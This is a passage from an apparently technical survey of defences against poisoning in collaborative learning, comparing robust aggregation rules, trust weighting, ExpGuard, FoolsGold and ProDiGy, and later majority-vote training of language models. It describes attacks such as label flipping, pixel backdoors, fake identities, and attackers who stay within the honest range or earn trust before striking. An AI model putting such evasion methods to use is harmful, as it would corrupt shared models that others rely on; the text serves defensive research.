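The plain average in that example is 0.45, which is closer to the honest average than the median or the trimmed mean is. Peng, Li and Ling (2024) argue for the plain average more generally in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*. Their result applies to groups that exchange gradients, provided that attackers only corrupt their training labels and otherwise follow the protocol, and that the honest collaborators' data differ enough. Restricting attackers in this way limits how far a bad input can be from the honest ones. Variation in the honest data increases the error of robust rules, because they discard or outvote honest inputs that are merely unusual.

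Soft labels similarly limit the effect of bad inputs, whatever the attacker does. With two bad members in a group of twenty, the plain average is off by at most 0.14. The best guarantee in terms of κ is 0.35 times the typical honest distance, which is weaker once that distance exceeds 0.4. With nine bad members, the plain average has the better guarantee once the distance exceeds 0.3. The distance is 0.71 if half the honest members are certain of one class and half of another. These comparisons cover only worst cases. Robust rules do better when honest members mostly agree, as in the experiments of Roux and colleagues with evenly divided data.

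A large benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about groups that share parameters or gradients. They tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Seven of the attacks corrupt training data, and some of these also manipulate the model. The table shows percentages averaged over these seven attacks on handwritten digits, for groups that exchange a gradient after every step. Attack success is the percentage of targeted examples on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

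| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Attack success, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.2 | 94.7 | 62.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.8 | 93.2 | 58.4 |
| Geometric median | 95.3 | 93.3 | 44.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.4 | 74.9 | 39.3 |
| Krum | 94.5 | 75.7 | 39.0 |
| Bulyan | 96.2 | 77.7 | 22.1 |

When the collaborators' data differed, the median, Krum and Bulyan lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the plain average lost almost none. But attackers were most successful against the plain average, and most of these attacks target chosen examples rather than overall accuracy. The geometric median looks like the best compromise here. When collaborators with different data trained for several steps before sending an update, the plain average lost its advantage, reaching 83.6% accuracy compared with 92.1% for the median.

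FLTrust, which relies on a server's clean labelled set, had the highest average accuracy on both datasets against the eight attacks that manipulate parameters or gradients directly. DnC came second. Like Cronus, this filter removes outliers along the direction of greatest variance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no method is robust when collaborators' data differ.

### Old rules with extra inputs

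Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, object to the continual design of new rules. They argue that many either need a clean dataset, which a server may be unable to get, or fail against new attacks. They instead propose FoundationFL, which makes the inputs more alike before applying the existing median or trimmed mean.

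1. The server forms two extreme lists, one with the highest value that anyone sent for each parameter and one with the lowest.
2. It measures each update's distance to the nearer of the two extremes, and picks the update for which this distance is largest.
3. It adds several copies of that update to the pool and takes the median or trimmed mean of everything.

Fang and colleagues report that this method beat existing ones in tests with six datasets and twelve attacks, and they prove that it converges under attack given certain assumptions. They designed it for parameters, and it does not work for soft labels. Probabilities must sum to one, so a label that is extremely high for one class is usually low for the others, which puts it far from both extremes. In the running example, the extremes are (0.8, 0.2, 1) and (0, 0, 0.1). The two sound labels are 0.73 and 0.81 from their nearer extreme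 and the bad one is 0.82 from its own, so the server would copy the bad label. Adding two copies makes the median (0, 0, 1).

### Krum on a summary of each model

*LIBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies Krum and Bulyan to summaries of how each model behaves, which are much smaller than the model's parameters. Collaborators still share their parameters, but the server compares the summaries to decide whose parameters to use.

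1. Each collaborator generates ten random inputs for every class and adjusts them until its own model gives that class a high logit.
2. It records the model's logits for all classes on these inputs and averages them within each class. With ten classes, the summary is a table of 100 numbers.
3. The server runs Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan's first stage on the summaries, and then combines the parameters of the collaborators it has selected.

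Krum uses only the order of the scores, so a small summary can replace millions of parameters if it ranks the collaborators in the same way. Tijani and colleagues prove a condition for this. Suppose that no two honest summaries are more than Δ apart and that every bad one is at least (1 + γ)Δ from every honest one. With ten collaborators, two of them bad, each score uses six neighbours. An honest collaborator has at least seven honest peers, so its score is at most 6Δ². For a bad one, there is only one other bad collaborator, so at least five of its six neighbours are honest and its score is at least 5(1 + γ)²Δ². Krum therefore picks an honest collaborator if (1 + γ)² is greater than 6/5, which means γ must be above about 0.10.

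The experiments used photographs of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 25 malicious collaborators among 100. Each round involved ten collaborators, or twelve for Bulyan, and two of them were always malicious. The attackers either flipped labels or planted a *backdoor*, a small pattern of pixels that makes the model give a chosen answer. Without a defence, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset, network and attack. In those 11, all three rules kept it below 20% when they used the summaries. Ordinary Bulyan failed once, when the attack succeeded 53% of the time. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean kept attack success below 40% in only five combinations, and backdoors succeeded against them at least 86% of the time.

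Using summaries also raised ordinary accuracy by a median of 4.2 points for Krum and 3.6 for Multi-Krum, but made almost no difference for Bulyan. However, generating the inputs took between 78% and 217% as long as a round of local training.

All the collaborators had similar data, which is the easiest case for Krum. An honest specialist would increase Δ, and the bad summaries would then have to be further away for the proof to hold. The attackers did not try to evade the defence. A malicious collaborator could send a false summary, or look for harmful changes to its model that leave the summary almost unchanged. Tijani and colleagues point out that a network with 4.9 million parameters has over four million independent directions in which small changes would leave the summary almost unchanged. They did not test groups that mix different kinds of network, although the summaries would allow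 a comparison.

A group that already shares predictions can use them as a summary of each model. It could run Krum once on everyone's predictions for the whole shared set and use the chosen collaborator's labels throughout. But Krum's inputs would then be long vectors again, and a collaborator could hide a few false labels among many good ones.

### Trust weights compared with robust rules

Trust weights based on agreement depend on the truster's own predictions, so they can still work when most collaborators are bad, provided that the truster's model is good. Robust aggregation rules depend on the majority instead, so they fail when most labels are bad, but they protect a collaborator whose own model is poor.

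Weighting by distance from the group's average has neither advantage. Chang and colleagues needed only two malicious members to defeat two such methods. One sends an extreme input, which pulls the average away from the honest members, and the other sends a value exactly at the new average and receives nearly all the weight. Trust by agreement does not have this weakness, because each member compares the others' labels with its own. Soft labels would also weaken the attack, because no input can be very far from the average.

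Robust rules are much better against a stubborn collaborator. If more than half of the labels are identical, the median and the geometric median return that label, so a stubborn minority has no influence once the honest members agree. Under trust by agreement, a stubborn minority can eventually pull the whole group to its label. Robust rules also work on each example separately, so they limit the influence of a collaborator that gives false labels for 1% of the examples, which would barely change its trust weight.

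The same property makes them give honest specialists little influence. In the earlier example of a clinic that alone recognises a melanoma, the geometric median gives melanoma a probability of only 0.22 and the clinic a weight of 2%, compared with 14% under trust by agreement. The clinic's good record on other photographs does not raise its weight, because the rule is applied to each photograph separately.

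None of these rules strictly requires a server. If everyone broadcasts their predictions, each collaborator can compute the same pseudo-label alone, unless a malicious member sends different labels to different people. Aggregating predictions takes little computation. Roux and colleagues computed the geometric medians for 100,000 examples with ten classes in 0.15 seconds per round.

| | Trust by agreement | Median, geometric median or Cronus filter | Krum and Bulyan |
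|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The truster's own predictions are mostly right | Fewer than half of the labels for an example are bad | Bad members are under about a half (Krum) or a quarter (Bulyan), and the group knows a limit on their number |
| Bound on harm in one round | 1.41 times the bad members' total weight | Depends on how much honest members disagree; small when they agree | The same |
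| Stubborn minority once honest members agree | Keeps pulling | No pull | No pull |
| Honest specialist | Loses some weight on every example | Nearly or entirely outvoted where it differs | Discarded where it differs |
| Server | Not needed | Optional | Optional |
| Work per example for n collaborators and C classes | About n²C for the whole group | About nC per step for the geometric median; about C³ + n for the filter | About n²C |

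A group can also combine trust weights with the geometric median, since the median allows unequal weights. Each collaborator could compute a geometric median that weights the others in proportion to its trust in them. Bad members would then need more than half of that collaborator's trust, rather than a majority of the members, to change a label on which the honest members agree.

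## Using past behaviour, and facing attackers who stay close to the honest group

The median, the geometric median and the Cronus filter treat each example separately, so a collaborator that has sent thousands of bad labels counts as much on the next example as one with a clean record. Roux and colleagues designed a defence, ExpGuard, that uses each collaborator's past behaviour. It keeps a weight for each collaborator, lowers it when their labels lie far from the group's, and carries it over into the next round.

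### How the weights change

In the most successful version, which uses a filter, the server does the following in each round:

1. For every shared example, it computes the average label and the direction in which the labels vary most, as the Cronus filter does.
2. It measures how far each collaborator's label lies from the average along that direction, and adds this distance to the collaborator's score zᵢ.
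3. After the last example, it multiplies each collaborator's weight pᵢ by exp(−zᵢ).
4. It rescales the weights to sum to one and uses them to average the labels for every example.

Only differences between scores matter, because the rescaling in step 4 cancels whatever all the scores have in common. Suppose that 11 honest and 9 malicious collaborators start with equal weights, and that the malicious ones score higher by a gap g in every round. After T rounds, the malicious members hold

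9e^(−gT) / (11 + 9e^(−gT))

of the total weight, which was 45% at the start.

| Gap in score per round | Bad share after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 33% | 23% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 43% | 40% |

A steady gap also stops a stubborn collaborator from pulling the group all the way to its label. The collaborator's weight shrinks by a constant factor each round, so the sum of its weights is finite. With nine honest collaborators, one stubborn one and a gap of 0.5, the honest labels would move about 15% of the way to the stubborn label, however many rounds followed.

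The gap depends on what fraction of the collaborators are malicious. Suppose the honest members all send one label and the malicious ones all send another, a distance D away. If a fraction α is malicious, the average lies αD from the honest label and (1 − α)D from the malicious one, so the gap is (1 − 2α)D. With nine malicious members in twenty, the gap is a tenth of D, or at most 0.14 per example. When half the members are malicious, the gap is zero, and beyond that the rule would penalise the honest members.

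The scale of the scores matters too. The pseudocode adds up the distances over the shared set instead of averaging them. With 90,000 images, two honest collaborators whose distances differed by 0.0001 per image would have scores 9 apart, and one would end the first round with about 8,000 times the weight of the other. The experiments presumably rescaled the scores. But with averaging, even the largest possible gap of 0.14 would leave the nine attackers with 17% of the weight after ten rounds. A group has to choose a scale that removes attackers quickly without magnifying chance differences between honest members.

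Chang and colleagues used two malicious members to defeat an update of the same form as step 3 in a group that shared parameters. Bounded soft labels make that attack much weaker. Suppose a group of twenty has 18 honest members who agree, and one attacker pulls the average away from them while the other matches the average. The first attacker can move the average by only about 0.07, so in one round the honest members' weights fall by just 7% relative to the second attacker's.

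### ExpGuard under attack

Roux and colleagues tested ExpGuard on CINIC-10 in the same set-up as the other rules, with nine of the 20 collaborators malicious. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over two runs.

| What the malicious members vote for | Plain average | Cronus filter | Geometric median | ExpGuard with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, all 20 honest | 80.2 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
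| A random class for each image | 76.9 | 76.6 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| The class that honest members find least probable | 54.6 | 71.1 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| The class least similar to the honest favourite | 45.9 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 79.2 |
| Least probable class, staying within the honest range | 75.3 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Least similar class, staying within the honest range | 74.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 72.9 |

The attack based on class similarity did the most damage to the plain average, but lowered ExpGuard's score by only 1.3 points. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar, with ExpGuard reaching 85.5% under this attack and 86.2% without an attack. The researchers built this attack using class similarities from an already trained model. Real attackers might not have such a model, so the result estimates the most damage the attack could do.

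Memory alone doesn't explain the improvement. ExpGuard can also carry weights from round to round with other aggregation rules. Under the similarity attack on CINIC-10, adding this memory changed the plain average from 45.9% to 45.8%, the Cronus filter from 65.9% to 66.1% and the geometric median from 71.2% to 71.9%. Roux and colleagues write that ExpGuard significantly improves every rule, but these figures show hardly any gain. Most of the benefit seems to come from how the filter scores collaborators over the whole shared set. Running the same filter without memory would show how much the past rounds add, but the published tables don't include such a run.

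The scoring is fast when there are few classes. It took 0.08 seconds per round for 100,000 images with ten classes, and 3.2 seconds for 60,000 images with a hundred classes.

### Attackers within the honest range

In the last two rows of the table, each label the attackers send is a mixture of labels that honest collaborators sent for the same image, so it stays within the honest range. This makes the attack weaker but harder to detect. ExpGuard's accuracy drops to about 73%, slightly below the plain average's 74% to 75%. The Cronus filter and the geometric median do worse than both.

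A robust rule can do worse than the plain average, even on a single class probability. Suppose eleven honest collaborators assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and so on up to 0.90 to the correct class, for an average of 0.70. Nine malicious collaborators all send 0.50. The plain average of the twenty values is 0.61, but the median is 0.52, because the honest values are spread out and the attackers' identical values at one end pull the median towards them. The geometric median is vulnerable for much the same reason.

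ExpGuard depends on a gap in scores, which is small when attackers look honest. With a gap of 0.02, nine attackers still have 40% of the weight after ten rounds, and the result is close to a plain average. That may be why the two methods are within about two points of each other here.

Even a guarantee that the final label is a mixture of honest labels does not help against such attackers. If every malicious label is itself a mixture of honest labels, any weighted average of all the labels is one too, so the guarantee holds while the attackers still choose where in the honest range the result falls.

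Attackers who stay close to the honest group can move the result further when honest members disagree more. If all the honest labels for an image are the same, an attacker that stays within their range has to send that label too, but if they are far apart, it can send whichever is most harmful. Roux and colleagues tested only evenly divided data and left uneven data to future work, so the drop to 73% is probably an optimistic estimate for hospitals with different patients.

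### When a record misleads

ExpGuard assumes that a collaborator that was far from the group in the past is likely to be wrong now. An honest specialist's small disadvantage therefore grows over many rounds. Suppose a clinic that recognises melanomas scores 0.1 higher than the general hospitals in every round. Its weight is 37% of theirs after ten rounds and less than 1% after 50. Trust by agreement would also give the clinic a low weight, but would recalculate it each round instead of multiplying the penalties.

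A good record can also be misleading, because attackers can build one deliberately. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers malicious collaborators that behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. If the nine attackers in the earlier calculation behave honestly for nine rounds and attack only in the tenth, with a gap of 0.5, they still have 33% of the weight in that round, compared with 0.5% if they had attacked in every round. Because the server of Roux and colleagues restarts its model each round, the labels from the last round determine the final model.

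EnCAgg therefore judges every round separately. It is designed for groups that share gradients, and the server needs the identities of at least two collaborators that are certainly honest.

1. The server reduces the gradients to the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It groups the gradients that lie close together, using the distance between two known honest members to decide what counts as close. It keeps the honest cluster and, for now, the scattered gradients that belong to no cluster.
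3. A small generator model produces artificial gradients around the edge of the honest cluster.
4. The server groups everything again. The artificial gradients can link unusual honest members to the cluster, and the server discards whatever remains outside it.

Zhang and colleagues report that this method beat the existing methods they tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset, with both low and high fractions of malicious members. A group of hospitals may find it easier to name two honest members than to label a clean test set. But if both are general hospitals, the distance between them gives little indication of how far an honest specialist hospital may lie from the cluster.

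### Errors on a few chosen examples

A collaborator can also keep a good record by sending false labels for only a few examples. If all examples count equally, disagreeing completely with the truster on 2% of the shared set lowers its average similarity by at most 0.02. In a group of ten that otherwise agrees, its weight falls from 10% to 9.8%.

The confidence factor of Fan and colleagues can make errors easier or harder to detect. If the chosen examples count ten times as much as the others because the truster is certain of them, the average similarity falls by 17%. If they count a tenth as much because the truster is uncertain of them, it falls by only 0.2%. Errors are therefore hardest to detect on examples where the truster is uncertain, and a small weight is enough to change the label on those same examples.

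Remembering past behaviour helps somewhat here, because small penalties add up. If ExpGuard's scores are averages over the shared set, one such collaborator among ten scores at most 0.023 higher than the rest in each round. Its weight would fall to about 8% after ten rounds and 3.5% after 50. But an honest collaborator with different data could easily score more than 0.023 above the rest, and its weight would then fall faster.

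One defence is to give each collaborator a separate weight for each class, as *CRAD* and *CALM* do. If the false labels are all on images that the truster assigns to one class, the collaborator's similarity for that class falls sharply and its other weights don't change. Separate weights don't help if the false labels are spread evenly across classes, because the average similarity then falls by only 2% in every class.

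Separate weights for each class are also based on less evidence. If similarity typically varies by 0.3 from one example to the next, an average over 2,500 examples has a standard error of 0.006, while an average over 25 examples of one class has a standard error of 0.06. An error rate of 2% would be too small to detect in the smaller sample.

Taken to its limit, this reply means giving each collaborator a separate weight for every example. Those weights have to come from something other than agreement on the example itself, such as performance on similar labelled examples, as in the method of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues. Otherwise, the truster would give weight only to collaborators that already agree with it.

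There is little direct evidence about targeted errors in groups that share predictions. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks on overall accuracy from attacks on chosen examples, but tested only the first kind. The attacks of Roux and colleagues also aim to lower overall accuracy. An attack that caused errors on 2% of the test images would lower overall accuracy by at most two points, while the geometric median's result under the similarity attack had a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs. Tests that measure only overall accuracy could therefore easily miss a successful targeted attack.

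The nearest evidence comes from Fung and colleagues, whose attack on a group that shared parameters wiped out its ability to recognise one digit but barely affected the others. Hinton and colleagues used soft labels to train a network that learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, which suggests that false soft labels could do similar damage.

### False identities

False identities defeat a small trust weight because their weights add up. With the similarities of the running example, if the bad collaborator joins under k names, the first sound one gives all the copies together a weight of

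0.136k / (1.988 + 0.136k).

| Number of copies | Combined weight under trust by agreement | Combined weight under plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 33% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 71% |
| 10 | 41% | 83% |
| 15 | 51% | 88% |

After one round, trust weighting gives the copies far less weight than plain averaging does, but this advantage does not last. The copies agree perfectly with one another, so each gives nearly all its trust to the other copies and itself. If the weights stay fixed and every model fits its pseudo-labels exactly, ten copies end up with 94% of the influence on the consensus, compared with 83% under plain averaging.

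Checking who joins is the most reliable remedy. A group of ten hospitals can do this, but it is harder for an open network of phones, so some defences look for signs that several identities belong to the same attacker.

Fung and colleagues proposed one such defence, FoolsGold, alongside their digit attack. False identities with a common goal send more similar updates than honest collaborators with different data do. FoolsGold compares collaborators' updates over past rounds and gives little weight to any collaborator whose updates closely resemble another's. An attacker therefore gains nothing by adding more false identities, because each one makes the others look more suspicious.

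This reverses trust by agreement, which treats similarity as a sign of accuracy. The conflict is severe for soft labels, because good models tend to give the same answer to the same example. A simplified version of FoolsGold would give each collaborator a weight proportional to one minus its highest similarity to any other. In the original group of three, the two sound collaborators would score 0.012 each and the bad one 0.864, so the bad one would get 97% of the weight. FoolsGold was meant for updates that vary because collaborators have different data, but honest predictions become more alike as a group approaches consensus.

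Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, try to reward closeness and punish suspicious uniformity at once. Their method, ProDiGy, applies to groups that share gradients. It assumes that the server knows the number of bad members, f, and that they are fewer than half of the N collaborators. The server multiplies two scores for each collaborator:

- The *proximity score* is one divided by the sum of squared distances to other collaborators, leaving out the f − 1 nearest and the f farthest.
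- The *dissimilarity score* takes the f gradients closest to the collaborator's, including its own, and divides their standard deviation by the length of their average.

The server sets the f lowest products to zero and averages the remaining gradients, weighted by their products. The proximity score leaves out the nearest neighbours so that a bad member gains nothing from being close to its accomplices. If f copies send identical gradients, their dissimilarity scores are zero, so their products are also zero.

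Honest members can still agree closely without losing their weight. If a cluster of honest gradients becomes half as wide while its average stays the same, the proximity score quadruples and the dissimilarity score halves, so their product doubles. FoolsGold does not compensate in this way. But an attacker can still reduce an honest collaborator's weight by copying its gradients, because exact copies make the original look like a colluding attacker. Attackers can also vary their gradients slightly to avoid a dissimilarity score of zero.

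Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10, with the classes divided very unevenly, and on handwriting from different people. The groups had 10 to 100 members, 10% to 30% of them malicious. They report that ProDiGy kept the model useful in settings where the other rules failed, and that in other settings its worst results were better than those of the main alternatives. The tests did not cover soft labels, on which honest models can agree almost exactly.

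### How to test a defence

A fair test varies at least the fraction of bad members, how much honest members' data differ, and what the attackers know. The fraction should run from zero to just below the defence's claimed limit. Chang and colleagues tested each rule at the top of its range, which is the right place to look for failure. Intermediate fractions are useful too, since a group of ten hospitals is more likely to have one bad member than four.

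Tests should include attacks while varying the honest members' data from similar to very uneven. Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2024) found in *HYDRA-FL* that distillation techniques that help when data are uneven can also make a group lose more accuracy when attackers poison the models, so testing the two conditions separately is not enough. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) uses the differences between collaborators as a stand-in for how much attackers can achieve.

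Tests should include attackers ranging from those that know only their own data to those that know every honest prediction and the defence itself. Published tests make very different assumptions about what attackers know. In the *EnCAgg* tests by Zhang and colleagues, attackers do not know how the server combines updates, while Ergisi and colleagues assume that attackers know both the aggregation rule and the honest updates. An attack designed before a defence existed is a weak test of that defence. *Advancing Hybrid Defense* introduces a new attack that lowers accuracy further than earlier ones, and warns against regarding existing defences as secure.

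Evaluations should report a defence's lowest accuracy under any attack as the main result, because attackers can choose which attack to use. In the CINIC-10 tests, this worst-case accuracy is 45.9% for the plain average, 65.8% for the geometric median, 65.9% for the Cronus filter and 72.9% for ExpGuard. If the tests had left out attacks that stay within the honest range, the geometric median would look five points better than the Cronus filter.

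Switching between defences would improve little on this. *Advancing Hybrid Defense* proposes that the server choose adaptively among defences. If a server in the CINIC-10 tests always picked the best of the four defences for the attack it faced, its worst result would be 74.2%, only 1.3 points above ExpGuard alone. The server would also have to recognise the attack without seeing any true labels.

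Chang and colleagues measure robustness as the accuracy under the strongest attack divided by the accuracy without one. In the CINIC-10 tests, this ratio is 57% for the plain average, 81% for the geometric median, 82% for the Cronus filter and 91% for ExpGuard. The ratio can be high even when a defence has poor accuracy without an attack. In Chang and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, Cronus scored 97% but was 8.3 points less accurate than parameter averaging when everyone was honest. A report should therefore give both accuracies, as well as the accuracy of collaborators that train alone and of the honest members without the bad ones.

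Tests should report accuracy on the examples or classes that an attacker targets, as well as overall accuracy. If the group cannot verify identities, the tests should also let one attacker join under several names.

For a group of ten, three levels of data difference, three levels of attacker knowledge and one, two or four bad members make 27 combinations, plus three with no attack. Running each three times takes 90 runs for every defence and type of attack. Chance affects each result, so the lowest of so many will make that case look worse than it is. The researchers should repeat the worst case with new random seeds before they report it.

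## Groups of language models that train on pooled answers

Language models answer in free text, which cannot be averaged the way soft labels can, and two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may not share a sentence. Groups of language models therefore usually compare only the final answers, such as a number, and take the most common one as the pseudo-label. If 40% of the answers are 12 and 35% are 15, the label is 12 and the other answers are discarded. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the discarded answers may include the correct one, especially on hard questions.

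Language models also tend to be more alike than the image classifiers in earlier sections. Many start from the same base model or train on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

### Training on the majority answer

In the extreme case, every vote comes from the same model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used such votes for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their method needs no true answers:

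1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. The method keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if not.
4. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely, and the updated model votes again.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. The scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. The MATH-500 result was almost as good as when the model trained on the true answers. But its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

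The gains on AIME are surprising because the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues explain that 92% of the rewards were still correct. A wrong solution should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever its answer differs from the label, even if the label is wrong too. Suppose that 11 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 6 give the right one and the other 47 give scattered wrong answers. The label is wrong, but those 47 solutions, or 73% of the total, still get the correct reward.

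That percentage is less reassuring than it seems, because only the 11 wrong solutions get a reward of 1, so training on this question makes the wrong answer more common. The method has to make up for this on questions where the majority is right, and the majority is right less often on hard questions. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

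### When the majority is wrong

More votes do not fix a wrong majority. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model may favour a wrong answer, or a limited sample of its answers may happen to favour a different one from the model as a whole. For a question with two possible answers, if the model is right with probability ρ and votes m times, the chance of an unrepresentative sample is at most

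exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

This shrinks quickly as m grows, but the sample then represents the model's preference more faithfully, whether that preference is right or wrong.

| Number of votes | Majority is right if each vote is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each vote is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues show that a group generally can't detect a wrong preference without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks like a confident right one. Their method deals only with sampling error, by making more cautious updates on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

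Repeated training on majority answers makes a wrong majority larger. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared training on majority answers with training on true ones. The two did equally well at first, then accuracy under majority training fell while the model's agreement with itself kept rising. Accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward tested. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides good evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the fall, because performance stayed stable when the researchers removed them from training.

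Errors on one question can also affect others, because all the answers come from the same parameters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies this spread and cites an extreme case in which a model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Correcting the imbalance between answers changed the form of the collapse but didn't prevent it.

One remedy is to check answers with something other than a vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a second language model turns each solution into a short program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution's vote counts ω times instead of once. With ω = 3, three verified votes for the right answer would beat six unverified votes for a wrong one. On AIME 2024, this raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.8% with plain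 majority voting to 20.8%. On MATH-500, the gain was only 1.6 points, well within the variation between runs. The program follows the solution's own reasoning, so it presumably catches faulty arithmetic more reliably than a misread question.

All these votes come from a single model, so none of these experiments tests a malicious member.

### Different models make the same mistakes

*Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) trained four open-source language models together on pooled answers, giving more weight to models whose own repeated answers agree. It reports that the accuracy of the group's majority vote rose by 4.51%. But self-consistency is a poor defence against malicious members, since one that always sends the same wrong answer would be perfectly consistent and so get more weight.

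How much a group gains from voting depends on whether its members fail on the same questions. Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If the five voters make exactly the same errors, they always vote together and the majority is right 70% of the time. Voting can even reduce accuracy. Suppose all five are always right on 55% of the questions, but each is right only a third of the time on the rest. Each voter is still 70% accurate overall.

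| Pattern of errors | One voter | Majority of five | Majority of very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Identical | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Concentrated on the same hard questions | 70% | 64% | 55% |

The last column follows a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026). With enough voters, the majority is wrong on exactly the questions that a typical voter is more likely to get wrong than right.

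Real language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and designs.

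Newer results point the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. The number of independent voters that n correlated ones are worth is

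n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation. Thirty of these models are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones.

Giving each family of models a single vote helps only partly, because models from different families also make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that interpret images and text, shows that a large family can provide little more information than one of its members, even though all of them are counted. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average pair of models agreed on wrong answers 27 to 30 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2 to 7 points. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so a group can't establish that its members are independent by checking who made them.

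### Why shared errors undermine trust by agreement

When wrong answers are scattered at random, agreement is a sign of accuracy as long as the truster does better than chance. The truster must be more accurate than that if two models that are both wrong tend to give the same answer, even if they fail on unrelated questions. If their wrong answers coincide with probability s, the truster must be right with a probability above s/(1 + s). This threshold is 25% for random mistakes among four options, 37.5% at the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured, and about 47% at the 87% in the Colombian test. The truster's accuracy may well be below the threshold on the questions where a group most needs help.

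Models that fail on the same questions are a problem even for a fairly accurate truster. Suppose a truster answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. One collaborator gives exactly the same answers. A second answers 90 correctly, including the 70 that the truster got right, and repeats the truster's mistakes on the other ten. The truster agrees with the first collaborator on 100 questions and with the second on 80. If trust is proportional to agreement, the truster and the first collaborator get 36% of the weight each and the second gets 29%, so the second is outvoted on all 20 questions where it could have corrected the truster.

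Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one language model to grade others without an answer key. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A malicious member could presumably exploit this by running the same public model as the others and changing its answers only on the questions it wanted to corrupt.

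### Trust-weighted fine-tuning

Agreement is more useful when each member wants a model for its own kind of text, as in *Personalized Collaborative Fine-Tuning for On-Device Large Language Models*. In that paper, four to nine users each adapted GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, by training a set of added parameters less than 1% of that size. They exchanged updates to the added parameters every 25 training steps and averaged them using trust weights.

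Each user *i* scored every user *j*, itself included, and turned the scores into weights with the same exponential formula as Farina's, with γ = 1. The three scores were the cosine similarity of the added parameters, the negative loss of *j*'s model on *i*'s held-out text, and the negative distance between the two models' logits on a shared text. The table shows perplexity when each user had only one kind of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better.

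| Method | News on four topics | Wikipedia in three languages | Java code and English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 28.7 | 40.2 | 17.6 |
| Plain averaging | 32.1 | 53.2 | 16.7 |
| Trust by similar parameters | 31.9 | 49.3 | 16.8 |
| Trust by loss on held-out text | 28.3 | 37.2 | 16.2 |
| Trust by similar predictions | 28.7 | 36.9 | 16.2 |
| Weights based on the true mix of texts | 28.1 | 36.0 | 16.2 |

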